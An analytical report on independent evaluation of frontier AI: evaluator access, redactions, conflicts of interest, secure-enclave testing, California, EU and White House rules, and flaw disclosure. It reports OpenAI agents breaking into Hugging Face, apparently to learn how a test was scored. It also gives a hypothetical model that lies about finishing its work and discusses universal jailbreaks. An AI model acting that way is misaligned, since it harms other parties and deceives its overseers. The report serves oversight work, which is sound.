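METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows what evaluators can learn from a short visit. Outsiders could not determine why OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, because OpenAI held the records of what the agents had done and written.

METR's team could read such records on OpenAI's premises, and concluded in its August report that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers. Both explanations fit the attack as seen from outside, but they point to different problems with the agents' training.

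METR called the investigation "brief" in the title of its report. About 700 agents had joined the attack, so even if all three investigators had worked eight hours on each of their six days on site, they would have had about 12 minutes per agent. At that pace a team has to rely on samples and on software that summarises the records, so it could easily miss an unusual agent.

METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions from METR's report, except where noted. METR cannot give the same assurance about records the investigators never saw, because only OpenAI knows everything it left out of the evidence.

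### The argument over who controls the report

The investigation was a single project after an unusual incident. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised a more permanent arrangement. Both said they would welcome evaluators inside their companies with the same access as employees, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

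Outside experts responded on 18 September with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum is a network of organisations that test AI, including METR and Transluce. More than 100 people signed, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They set five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent of AI companies, keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings.
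- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be free to publish their methods, findings and evidence, and to speak directly to the company's board.
- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering results, for example with lawsuits, and evaluators should have funding that would survive a dispute.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do similar work, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

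Under the letter's proposal, a company could remove some details before publication, but only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customer information, privacy, security and public safety. The process would have a time limit. Several signatories run organisations that would do this work, so they have an interest in better access and steadier funding. The conditions would also require them to disclose their conflicts of interest and explain their methods.

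In private, the companies asked for more control than their public statements implied. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. Proposals included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

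*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying that both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October. One source added that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all its work with evaluators. Evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but it kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed confidential details, and evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

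The sources were anonymous, but Anthropic's reply partly confirms their account. Amodei had said evaluators should be free of editorial control, and a right to approve a report is a form of editorial control. New firms may well make more mistakes about a company's models, but the company could correct those by commenting on a draft and would not need a veto. New firms also have the most to lose by insisting on a finding the company dislikes, because they have no track record to help them find other work if the company ends the relationship.

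Looser terms may be workable. Stan reports that laboratories already use one contract, seen by Reuters, that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent.

OpenAI's November pilot showed what evaluators could get in practice. Transluce's terms meet some of the letter's conditions and fall well short of others.

| The September letter | Transluce's agreement with OpenAI |
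|---|---|
| Access equal to that of senior employees doing similar work | Selected models and records, which Transluce says are not comparable to employee-level access |
| Limited cuts to protect critical interests | OpenAI may request cuts to intellectual property "and other non-public information" |
| Publication of findings and evidence | No published results on internal-only models |
| Direct communication with the board | Direct access to a board committee, which receives the full findings |
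| No payment that depends on the findings | No payment |

The clause on "other non-public information" could matter a great deal, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. OpenAI might use the clause sparingly, but the wording allows it to ask for the removal of any fact that nobody outside the company knows.

NPR reported that many AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of OpenAI's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot, which OpenAI ran voluntarily, and praised its choice of evaluators, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge of 12 September. OpenAI had presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments to the White House and had not mentioned the pledge, which he took as a sign that the company was retreating. Transluce expects to do a fuller assessment with broader access in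 early 2027, so the pilot may be a first step.

### When a trade secret is also evidence

The companies' fear of losing secrets is reasonable. A training method can be expensive to develop, and a rival may be able to copy it from a short description. But as another of Reuters' sources pointed out, the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

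| Detail | Why a developer might keep it secret | What it tells a reader about risk |
|---|---|---|
| How the developer rewarded the model in training | Rivals could copy the method | Whether training encouraged deception |
| What the training data contained | Good data is expensive to collect and select | Whether the model has studied dangerous subjects |
| The point at which a filter blocks a request | Attackers could aim just below it | How much harmful material gets through |
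| How well an unreleased model performs | It shows rivals how far ahead the company is | Whether the danger is growing |

An evaluator might find that a model lies about finishing its work because a new training method rewards confident answers. If the evaluator removes the description of the method at the developer's request, readers of the published report learn only that the model sometimes lies about its work. Without knowing the cause, they can't tell whether the next model will have the same problem, or whether other companies that use similar methods should look for it.

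The evaluator could keep most of the value of publishing by describing the cause in general terms. For example, it could warn other developers that "the training rewarded answers that sounded confident" without giving them the method. If even that reveals too much, the evaluator can publish its judgement of how serious the problem is and give the evidence to a board committee or government institute.

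A time limit on redactions would also help, since a training method may be worth hiding for a year but be common knowledge after two. The letter's "time-limited redaction process" could mean only that the company has to finish its review quickly, but evaluators could also negotiate a date on which they may restore the redacted passages. The company would then have less reason to remove something merely because it was embarrassing, since the public would eventually see it.

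### The AEF-1 standard and its critics

Transluce will report its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard and checklist for third-party evaluations. METR and SecureBio have also begun to use it. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the standard dates to 4 December 2025, and Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which published it. Evaluators therefore write the standard for their own independence, much as developers do for their own security.

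AEF-1 requires that the developer have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, and AEF-1's checklist covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. The evaluator also needs enough technical access to assess the characteristic it is testing. Depending on the test, this can include the developer's standing instructions to the model, information about training, earlier internal results and known vulnerabilities. Under this rule, an evaluator that receives only finished answers from a filtered chatbot should not claim to have measured what the model can do without its filters.

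In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the rules on conflicts of interest are much weaker than those in medicine.

| AEF-1 rule | What it covers | What it misses, according to Bak-Coleman |
|---|---|---|
| The developer may not control the evaluator | An OpenAI-controlled firm that tests OpenAI | An Anthropic-controlled firm that tests OpenAI |
| The evaluator must disclose a competitor's shares in it | A rival that owns part of the evaluator | The rule requires disclosure but does not prevent the arrangement |
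| The checklist asks about simultaneous employment | A tester who also works for the developer | A tester who left the developer last month or has an offer to join it |

Some of these gaps have already come up in practice. An evaluator involved in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, but the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No", which was accurate. Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own list of disclosures, so METR apparently told readers more than the question required. His other examples include a researcher who left OpenAI, joined METR and was credited on a report that evaluated OpenAI. That report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the researcher's former job.

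Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an embedded assessor the following year. If Anthropic still owns shares, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose them but does not bar it from doing the assessment. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and OpenAI presumably knew of the investment when it chose the firm.

Other fields have stricter rules that evaluators could borrow. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Two American heart associations let an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer discuss a medical guideline but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

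A strict ban on former employees would exclude many of the people who know how to test advanced models, because they learned to do so at the companies that build them. If former employees instead had to disclose their past employment for a fixed period, someone who left OpenAI a year ago could still do the work, and readers would know about it. OpenAI's protocols for its November pilot include cool-off periods as well as conflict disclosures, which suggests that a gap between working for a developer and working for an evaluator is practical.

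An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, even if it takes no money from the developer and owns no shares in it. AEF-1 cannot remove that incentive while companies choose their own evaluators. Refusing a developer's money also doesn't rule out indirect ties to the industry. In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points to the charities and the movement of staff that connect many of the forum's members with AI companies. Shared funders and former colleagues don't prove that a finding is biased, but readers need to know about them for the same reason they need to know about direct payments.

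In September, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic is paying the firm, and acknowledged when it announced the arrangement that evaluation should not be funded this way.

Tech Policy Press describes one proposed alternative, a common fund to which the leading developers would contribute, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the first members. An evaluator would then depend less on any single company, although its income would still come from the industry. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, and criticises the present reliance on assessors that companies select. Such a body would do most for independence if it also assigned evaluators to companies, because a developer that could still choose the most lenient accredited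 evaluator would keep much of its influence regardless of who pays.

### Tests that the developer cannot read

Evaluators also have reasons to keep their questions secret. When they test a closed model through the developer's service, the company can read every question. It could add the questions to its training data, or study them to learn which abilities the evaluator is looking for. A contract can forbid this, as SecureBio's contracts do, but the evaluator has no easy way to check that the company complies.

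An evaluator could avoid the problem by running the model on its own computers, but the developer would have to hand over the weights. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) discusses an August report, "Double Blind Evals", by thirty researchers led by Andrew Trask of the nonprofit OpenMined. The researchers knew of no case in which a developer had given an outside evaluator the readable weights of a leading model to keep a test private.

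A secure enclave can protect both the developer's weights and the evaluator's questions. It is a sealed part of a computer's hardware whose contents even the machine's owner cannot normally read. The developer and evaluator first agree on a program that will put the questions to the model and score its answers. The hardware produces a signed hash of the program it has loaded, so both sides can confirm it is the one they agreed on. The developer then sends its encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends its encrypted questions. Each side releases its key only to the enclave. The program outputs only the results that both sides agreed to release.

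The developer never sees the questions, and the evaluator never sees the weights. If the program also records a hash of the weights, the developer can't later claim that a different file was the one tested. The evaluator would still need a way to confirm that customers are using the same model.

Zero-knowledge proofs could help with that, because they let someone prove that a calculation on secret data gave a certain result without revealing the data. A developer might use one to prove that a published score came from a particular set of weights without showing the weights to anyone outside the company.

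Both tools are difficult to use with the largest models. Charnock and colleagues report that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that privacy tools probably need to handle large calculations more efficiently before developers can rely on them widely. The Double Blind researchers have run a live evaluation on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which shows that the idea can work on a commercial model. But Google described that model at release as the fastest and cheapest of its 2.5 family, so the trial doesn't show what an evaluation would cost on a much larger one. Both sides also have to trust the hardware maker, since a flaw in the enclave could expose both the weights and the questions.

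A sealed test can make scoring mistakes harder to find. If only the total score leaves the enclave, nobody can read the answers and notice that the automated judge counted a refusal as a success. Letting the evaluator see the answers can reduce this risk, but answers about dangerous subjects need careful handling and may reveal something about how the developer trained the model.

Enclaves work best when an evaluator has fixed questions and knows in advance how to score the answers. They would have been much less useful to METR in August. To find out why the agents had attacked another company, investigators had to read what the agents wrote and follow up on anything odd, and they could not have written a program beforehand to do all of that.

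## What governments require to be published and what they keep secret

A government can demand records that an outside evaluator has to negotiate for, but it also decides who else may see them. California makes large developers publish documents about their safety work. In the European Union, developers send a detailed report to a regulator and publish a much shorter version. The White House tests models' hacking ability under a voluntary framework and has chosen not to publish the framework or the results.

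| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | White House framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer provides | A safety framework and a report on each new model | A full report on each model's risks, tests and protections | The model itself, about 30 days before release |
| Who receives it | The public, while a state agency gets summaries about internal use | The European AI Office, with a summary for the public where necessary | The US government and unnamed "trusted partners" |
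| What the public may not see | Trade secrets and details that affect security or public safety | Commercial secrets and details that would weaken protections | The criteria, methods and results |
| Who checks | The state Attorney General, through lawsuits | Outside evaluators and the AI Office | Government evaluators |
| Maximum fine for a false statement | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading the regulator | None made public |

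### California's public documents

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set danger thresholds, use third parties and protect unreleased model weights, among other things. With each new model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. A system card can serve as this report.

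The law lets developers choose their own tests and pass marks, but it makes their promises binding. The penalty clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer breaks its own framework. This also gives developers a reason to write vaguely, because a promise of "appropriate controls" is much harder to break than a promise of two-person approval for every access to a model's weights.

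A developer can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. So it could narrow a standard just before a launch, as Anthropic did in May 2025, and explain the change after the model was on sale.

Many security claims fall outside the law because it covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An email agent that leaks a customer's files falls far below that threshold. For hacking, the definition covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so the law may also not cover a claim that a chatbot refuses to help human hackers.

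Similarly, the law requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights, but its clause on stolen weights makes a theft a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign government stole a model's weights and no death or injury resulted, that clause would not require the company to tell anyone.

### Redactions and false statements in California

A developer may remove trade secrets from the documents it publishes, as well as details whose release would threaten public safety, national security or the developer's own cybersecurity. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. For example, a developer might write that it had cut six jailbreak transcripts because attackers could copy them. Readers would then know what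 was missing and could judge whether the reason was plausible.

The developer must explain its redactions only as far as the reason for secrecy allows. No agency reviews the redactions before publication, so a company that hid an embarrassing result by calling it a trade secret would probably be found out only if an employee complained or the Attorney General sued.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. Developers are exempt if they honestly believed what they wrote and had reasonable grounds for it at the time. For example, a company might report that its safeguards block 99% of requests for help with biological weapons when its automated judge missed half of the successful attacks. The company would probably avoid a penalty if it had no reason to doubt the judge, but its defence would be much weaker if its staff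 had warned that the judge was unreliable.

Without this exception, developers might publish as little as possible to avoid being penalized for honest mistakes. But the evidence of what a company knew is mostly inside the company, and only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The law therefore protects employees who report a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Even a successful lawsuit would cost a developer little, since $1 million is only 0.2% of the minimum revenue for a company to count as large.

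### What lawmakers removed from the California bill

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have given outsiders more to check. It required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). The final law requires a developer to describe only how it "approaches" a list of subjects.

The same draft would have required an independent audit every year from 2030. The auditor would have examined whether the developer had substantially followed its safety protocol, and then sent the Attorney General a high-level summary within 30 days. The draft exempted that summary from California's public records law, so the public would have had no right to see it. The audits would still have given the Attorney General a regular source of evidence other than the developer and its employees.

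According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments for models that developers use internally. Developers instead send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the summaries stay confidential.

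Keeping internal assessments confidential protects unreleased products from competitors, but the public then learns least about the newest models. OpenAI was testing the agents when they broke into Hugging Face, so a report published only when a model goes on sale could come too late. From January 2027 the emergency office will publish an annual report on serious incidents, but it will anonymise and combine the information. Readers may learn how many incidents happened without learning which company was responsible.

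### Reports to the European AI Office

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to comply. The Code is voluntary, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) notes that developers can show compliance by other appropriate methods. The experts who led the drafting said they expected its safety chapter to concern only 5 to 15 companies (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Safety & Security Chapter*).

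A developer that signs the chapter promises to give a report on each new model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, by the time the model goes on sale. The developer can take up to 15 more working days if it sends an interim report and the office thinks it is acting in good faith. It may redact the office's copy only if national security law requires it, but the public receives far less information than the office does.

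| Information | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Results of the relevant tests | All of them | A high-level description |
| Test methods, tasks and scoring | A description for each test | No specific duty |
| Sample inputs and outputs | At least five random samples per test, and more on request | No specific duty |
| Why the risks are acceptable | A detailed justification, with conditions that would undermine it | No specific duty |
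| Protections against misuse and theft | A description of all of them | A high-level description |
| Reports by outside evaluators | Any available, subject to confidentiality | No specific duty |

The AI Office therefore gets much of what Reed and colleagues found missing from developers' public reports in 2025, including how testers got the best performance from a model and what would overturn the company's conclusion. Developers must also compare a model's risk with protections in place to its risk when testers have drawn out its full abilities.

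The random samples let officials look for scoring mistakes themselves, though five will catch only common ones. If an automated judge got 10% of the answers wrong, the chance that five random samples would include at least one mistake is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

The AI Office would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. It can ask for more samples, but it would need either a reason to suspect a problem or a practice of asking routinely.

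Developers have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce serious risks. They may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would make their protections less effective, and under the Code they don't have to explain what they removed. California gives the public more on this point. If a developer left a failed test out of its European summary, the AI Office would know about the failure, but readers might not know that anything was missing. The AI Act's confidentiality rules also prevent the office from simply publishing the full report.

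### Who checks a European report

Signatories must have independent outside evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their models. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that does not depend on the developer for money, operations or management and reaches its conclusions free of the developer's control. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluator's test questions or the model's answers without permission, which addresses one of evaluators' main worries about testing a closed model.

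A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is as safe as an earlier one, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. A public call open for 20 working days would count as such a search. The developer then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This exception is sensible while qualified evaluators are scarce, but a company might qualify for it because its poor terms attracted no applicants.

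The Code also defines the relevant attackers more fully than California's law does. Its glossary describes a serious criminal group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. It includes senior managers and research team members among possible insider threats if they have access to sensitive resources. A developer cannot change these definitions by amending its own policy, but it still explains to the AI Office how its protections meet its security goal.

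The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules only on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than thirty companies received them. Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright and transparency. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

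Officials can also evaluate a model themselves, order the developer to correct a problem or restrict the model's sale. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. TIC's en la Web warns that a company can face this fine for answering a formal request with half-truths. The Code has no counterpart to California's ban on misleading the public, so the fine does more to protect the accuracy of what regulators receive than of what the public reads.

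The AI Office may struggle to use its powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. The experts who led the drafting of the Code had wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit. A small team can read reports from a dozen developers, but it would have trouble repeating many of their tests.

The Hugging Face break-in in July also raised doubts about whether the AI Office hears of problems in time. Signatories promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He also urged the AI Office to use its new powers more actively, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*,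 an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### The White House framework

President Trump signed the executive order behind the American framework on 2 June 2026. It asked developers for access to their advanced models about a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House had completed the framework by early August. Government evaluators use it to measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, and developers can decline to take part. Politico's sources expected it to cover only the most advanced products from American companies.

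The White House decided not to release the framework's text. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the public would not learn which companies the framework covers, what criteria evaluators use, who the "trusted partners" are or how officials reach their conclusions. The government would not publish the results either.

Cato argues that the secrecy defeats the purpose of the tests, which is to give the public a second opinion on a developer's claims. People cannot judge that opinion if they don't know who gave it or how they reached it. They may suspect that officials favoured a company with political connections, or punished one without them. Cato says the same suspicion can arise when the government restricts a model, as it did with export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models.

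The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. The 28 organisations that signed it, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security, but they wanted to see the standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

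The letter also raises a competition problem. If only the largest developers know what the government looks for, they can prepare for the tests, while smaller companies and open-source developers cannot. The largest companies may also influence the rules unnoticed. Members of Congress have to write AI laws without knowing how the government's tests work.

### The defence of secrecy

A commentary in Semafor partly defends keeping the tests secret. It argues that they are mainly useful for giving the government early warning of what new models can do. That knowledge could help with both cyberattacks and defence, and a government would want to keep it private. The commentary concedes, however, that keeping the whole process secret does not inspire confidence, and that nobody approves medicines or tests cars that way.

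This is a good reason to withhold test tasks, successful attacks and perhaps detailed scores. A foreign intelligence service could use a record of how a model broke into a particular system. It would gain very little from the definition of a "covered model", which Cato gives as an example of information that officials could safely publish. A model's general level of ability isn't much of a secret either, since OpenAI publicly gave GPT-6 Astra its highest danger rating for cybersecurity in September.

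The commentary also argues that there is little to hide, because nobody can yet certify an AI model as safe. It compares today's models with 1920s aircraft, which became safe only after decades of regulation and scientific progress. If the science is that immature, outside criticism of the government's methods would be especially valuable. Officials could also state publicly that the tests do not certify safety. Otherwise, a developer could mention that its model had gone through government testing and let customers assume it had passed.

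### What a secret pass can tell outsiders

The framework improves on developer-only assessment because officials can run their own tests and reach their own conclusions. They do not profit from the launch and may know things about foreign hackers that the developer doesn't. But outsiders can't check the officials' work any better than they could check the company's.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerously good at hacking, then hears that the government tested it and raised no objection. If the test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, the chance that this model is dangerous falls to

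(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

If the test catches only 10% of dangerous models, the same news leaves the chance that the model is dangerous at about 9.5%, almost where it started. The outsider cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth without knowing the tasks, the number of attempts or how evaluators tried to get the model's best performance. The framework may also have no pass mark.

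Officials also have their own interests. An administration that wants American companies to stay ahead of China has a reason not to delay their products, and a government that might use a model's hacking ability has a reason not to publicize it. These motives don't show that the evaluators are biased, but an independent reviewer with a security clearance could check their work and publish a short judgement of its quality, much as an auditor can for a private company.

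### Britain's access to new models

The UK AI Security Institute offers a partial alternative, since it publishes some of its results. But in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). People in Britain feared that the US government would become the only one to review advanced models. Semafor gives no reason for Anthropic's decision.

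If a model goes to the White House but not to the British institute, the public may get no government test results for it. The public also loses the benefit of a second team with different ideas. When the American and British institutes jointly attacked a Claude agent, their attacks succeeded far more often than the older ones, and the public could read about the results. Semafor's report concerns only one model, however, and the British institute may still test later ones.

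On the day of Semafor's report, Anthropic promised to give "wide-ranging access" to an organisation that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI. A private evaluator may be freer to publish than a government institute, depending on its contract, but it is less likely to have secret intelligence about the attackers a model might help.

### The September accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the end of September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord originally set no dates.

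*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists deadlines that the White House published on 3 December. Each company has agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Each should have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Each also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

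None of these commitments requires a company to publish an audit result. Only the commitment about the plan for safety controls calls for a public announcement. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work, so a company can meet the December commitment by signing a contract.

Companies must hire their auditors a month before their internal minimum standards are due, so an auditor may check a company against rules that the company wrote after choosing the auditor. Such an audit could still expose staff who ignore the rules, but it would not show whether the rules were strong enough.

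Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so it would gain if companies had to use accredited auditors. Her question is still reasonable, because the published deadlines don't mention auditor qualifications. A company could hire a specialist that tries to steal its model weights, or a consultancy that reads its policies and interviews a few managers.

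Other rules might reveal some of the findings. Suppose an auditor finds that only six of a company's ten controls against catastrophic misuse work, and the company announces that "an external auditor has reviewed our safety controls". California's Attorney General might argue that this true statement is misleading under SB 53, but would first have to learn what the auditor found. If the company follows the EU Code and the audit counts as one of its independent security reviews, it would have to send the AI Office any available report, as far as its confidentiality agreements allow. European officials could then read an audit that was arranged under an American accord but is not available to the American public.

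## What developers do with flaws that outsiders find

Auditors, evaluators and independent researchers can find flaws in an AI model, but usually only the developer can fix them. Supporters of publishing evaluations expect publicity to push developers to act. Researchers have begun to check whether developers do act, although they can see only the responses that companies make public.

### How often developers respond in public

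In November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors published the study *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* through the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. They examined 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models.

The researchers classed 211 of the findings as adverse, meaning that a test result about an identifiable model or developer might indicate a credible safety hazard under developers' own public safety frameworks. They had set criteria for significant risk in advance, and 179 findings met them. For 154 of those 179 (86.0%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. They documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding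 action.

The study counted a company as having responded only if the company publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. For example, if an evaluator reported that an agent obeys instructions hidden in calendar invitations, and the developer added a filter a week later but announced only "improved safeguards", the study would record no response, just as it would if the developer had done nothing.

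The 14% of findings that did get a public response therefore depends on two unknown shares:

share with a public response = (share of flaws fixed) × (share of fixes announced and attributed)

If developers fixed 20% of the flaws and properly announced 70% of the fixes, the public would see responses to 14% of the flaws, the same share as if they fixed 70% and properly announced 20%. Developers would be ignoring most of the risks that outsiders find in the first case, but mostly failing to announce their fixes in the second. The Belfer Center researchers acknowledge this limit of public evidence and conclude only that there is little public evidence of consistent responses. Some findings were also only about three months old when the study appeared, so developers may still have been working on them.

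An outsider could try the attack again to check whether the developer fixed a flaw, but evaluators often withhold the details needed to repeat it. An outsider who has those details and finds that the attack now fails would still need the developer's records to tell whether the developer repaired the weakness, blocked that exact wording or replaced the model for unrelated reasons.

The study also cannot show whether publication changed what developers did, because it has no comparable group of flaws that evaluators reported only in private. Such flaws are hard to count. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an exit clause in an evaluator's agreement can let the developer keep adverse findings from the public, who would learn only that a review had taken place. Those findings would not appear on the Belfer Center's list. Developers might fix them more often, because they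 had invited the evaluator, or less often, because they faced no public scrutiny.

Claude Fable 5's suspension suggests that outside pressure can change a developer's conduct. The US government cut off access to the model within days of its launch over an alleged cyber jailbreak. When access returned about two weeks later, Anthropic opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks and set up a team to monitor submissions around the clock, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) attribute the programme's unusually open terms to this pressure. But the pressure came from a government that could stop sales, which most evaluators who publish critical reports cannot do.

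### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

In ordinary software security, a finder and a company usually deal with a flaw in this order:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately, with enough detail for the company to reproduce it.
2. The company confirms the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. The finder agrees to an embargo, a limited period of public silence.
4. The company writes a fix and sends it to users.
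5. The finder publishes the flaw after the fix or when the embargo ends.

An embargo on publishing a flaw protects users while the company works on a fix, and its end date gives the company a reason to hurry. When a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can handle the negotiations. The CERT Coordination Center, based at the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has done this since 1988. No single company can use the center's process to suppress a finding indefinitely.

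AI developers follow similar rules when they find flaws in other people's software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets a target of sharing details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, though the release of a patch also affects the timing. It allows exceptions for compelling security reasons.

This process suits many AI flaws poorly because step 4 assumes that the company can write a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google considers disclosure programmes the wrong solution for jailbreaks, which it says take long-term work across several disciplines to fix. They disagree because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both positions have some support. A filter can stop a known trick quickly, but a developer that fixes one universal jailbreak, which works across many kinds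 of harmful request, may have many left. Research by one of the two writers found tens to hundreds of them in two of four leading models, using only combinations of simple techniques that were already public.

### Two kinds of flaw in Transluce's policy

Transluce, one of the evaluators in OpenAI's November pilot, deals with this difficulty by setting a deadline for only one of two kinds of flaw. This rule is in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which it adopted in August 2026 and which also meets a requirement of the AEF-1 standard.

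| | Security vulnerability | Behavioural flaw |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A reproducible weakness that attackers could soon use to do concrete harm, and that has a specific, feasible fix | A pattern in how the model behaves or in how its safeguards work |
| Examples | A break-in to the system, or a universal jailbreak | Flattery, deception, manipulation, or bad responses about mental health |
| Does the developer hear first? | Generally yes | Transluce decides case by case |
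| When the public hears | Generally within 60 days of the developer | No fixed period |

For a behavioural flaw, Transluce considers whether the developer is able and likely to fix it during a delay, and whether secrecy would protect anyone. An attacker gains almost nothing from a report that a chatbot encourages users' delusions, but customers can use it to choose a safer product straight away. Delaying the report by 60 days would therefore mostly protect the developer.

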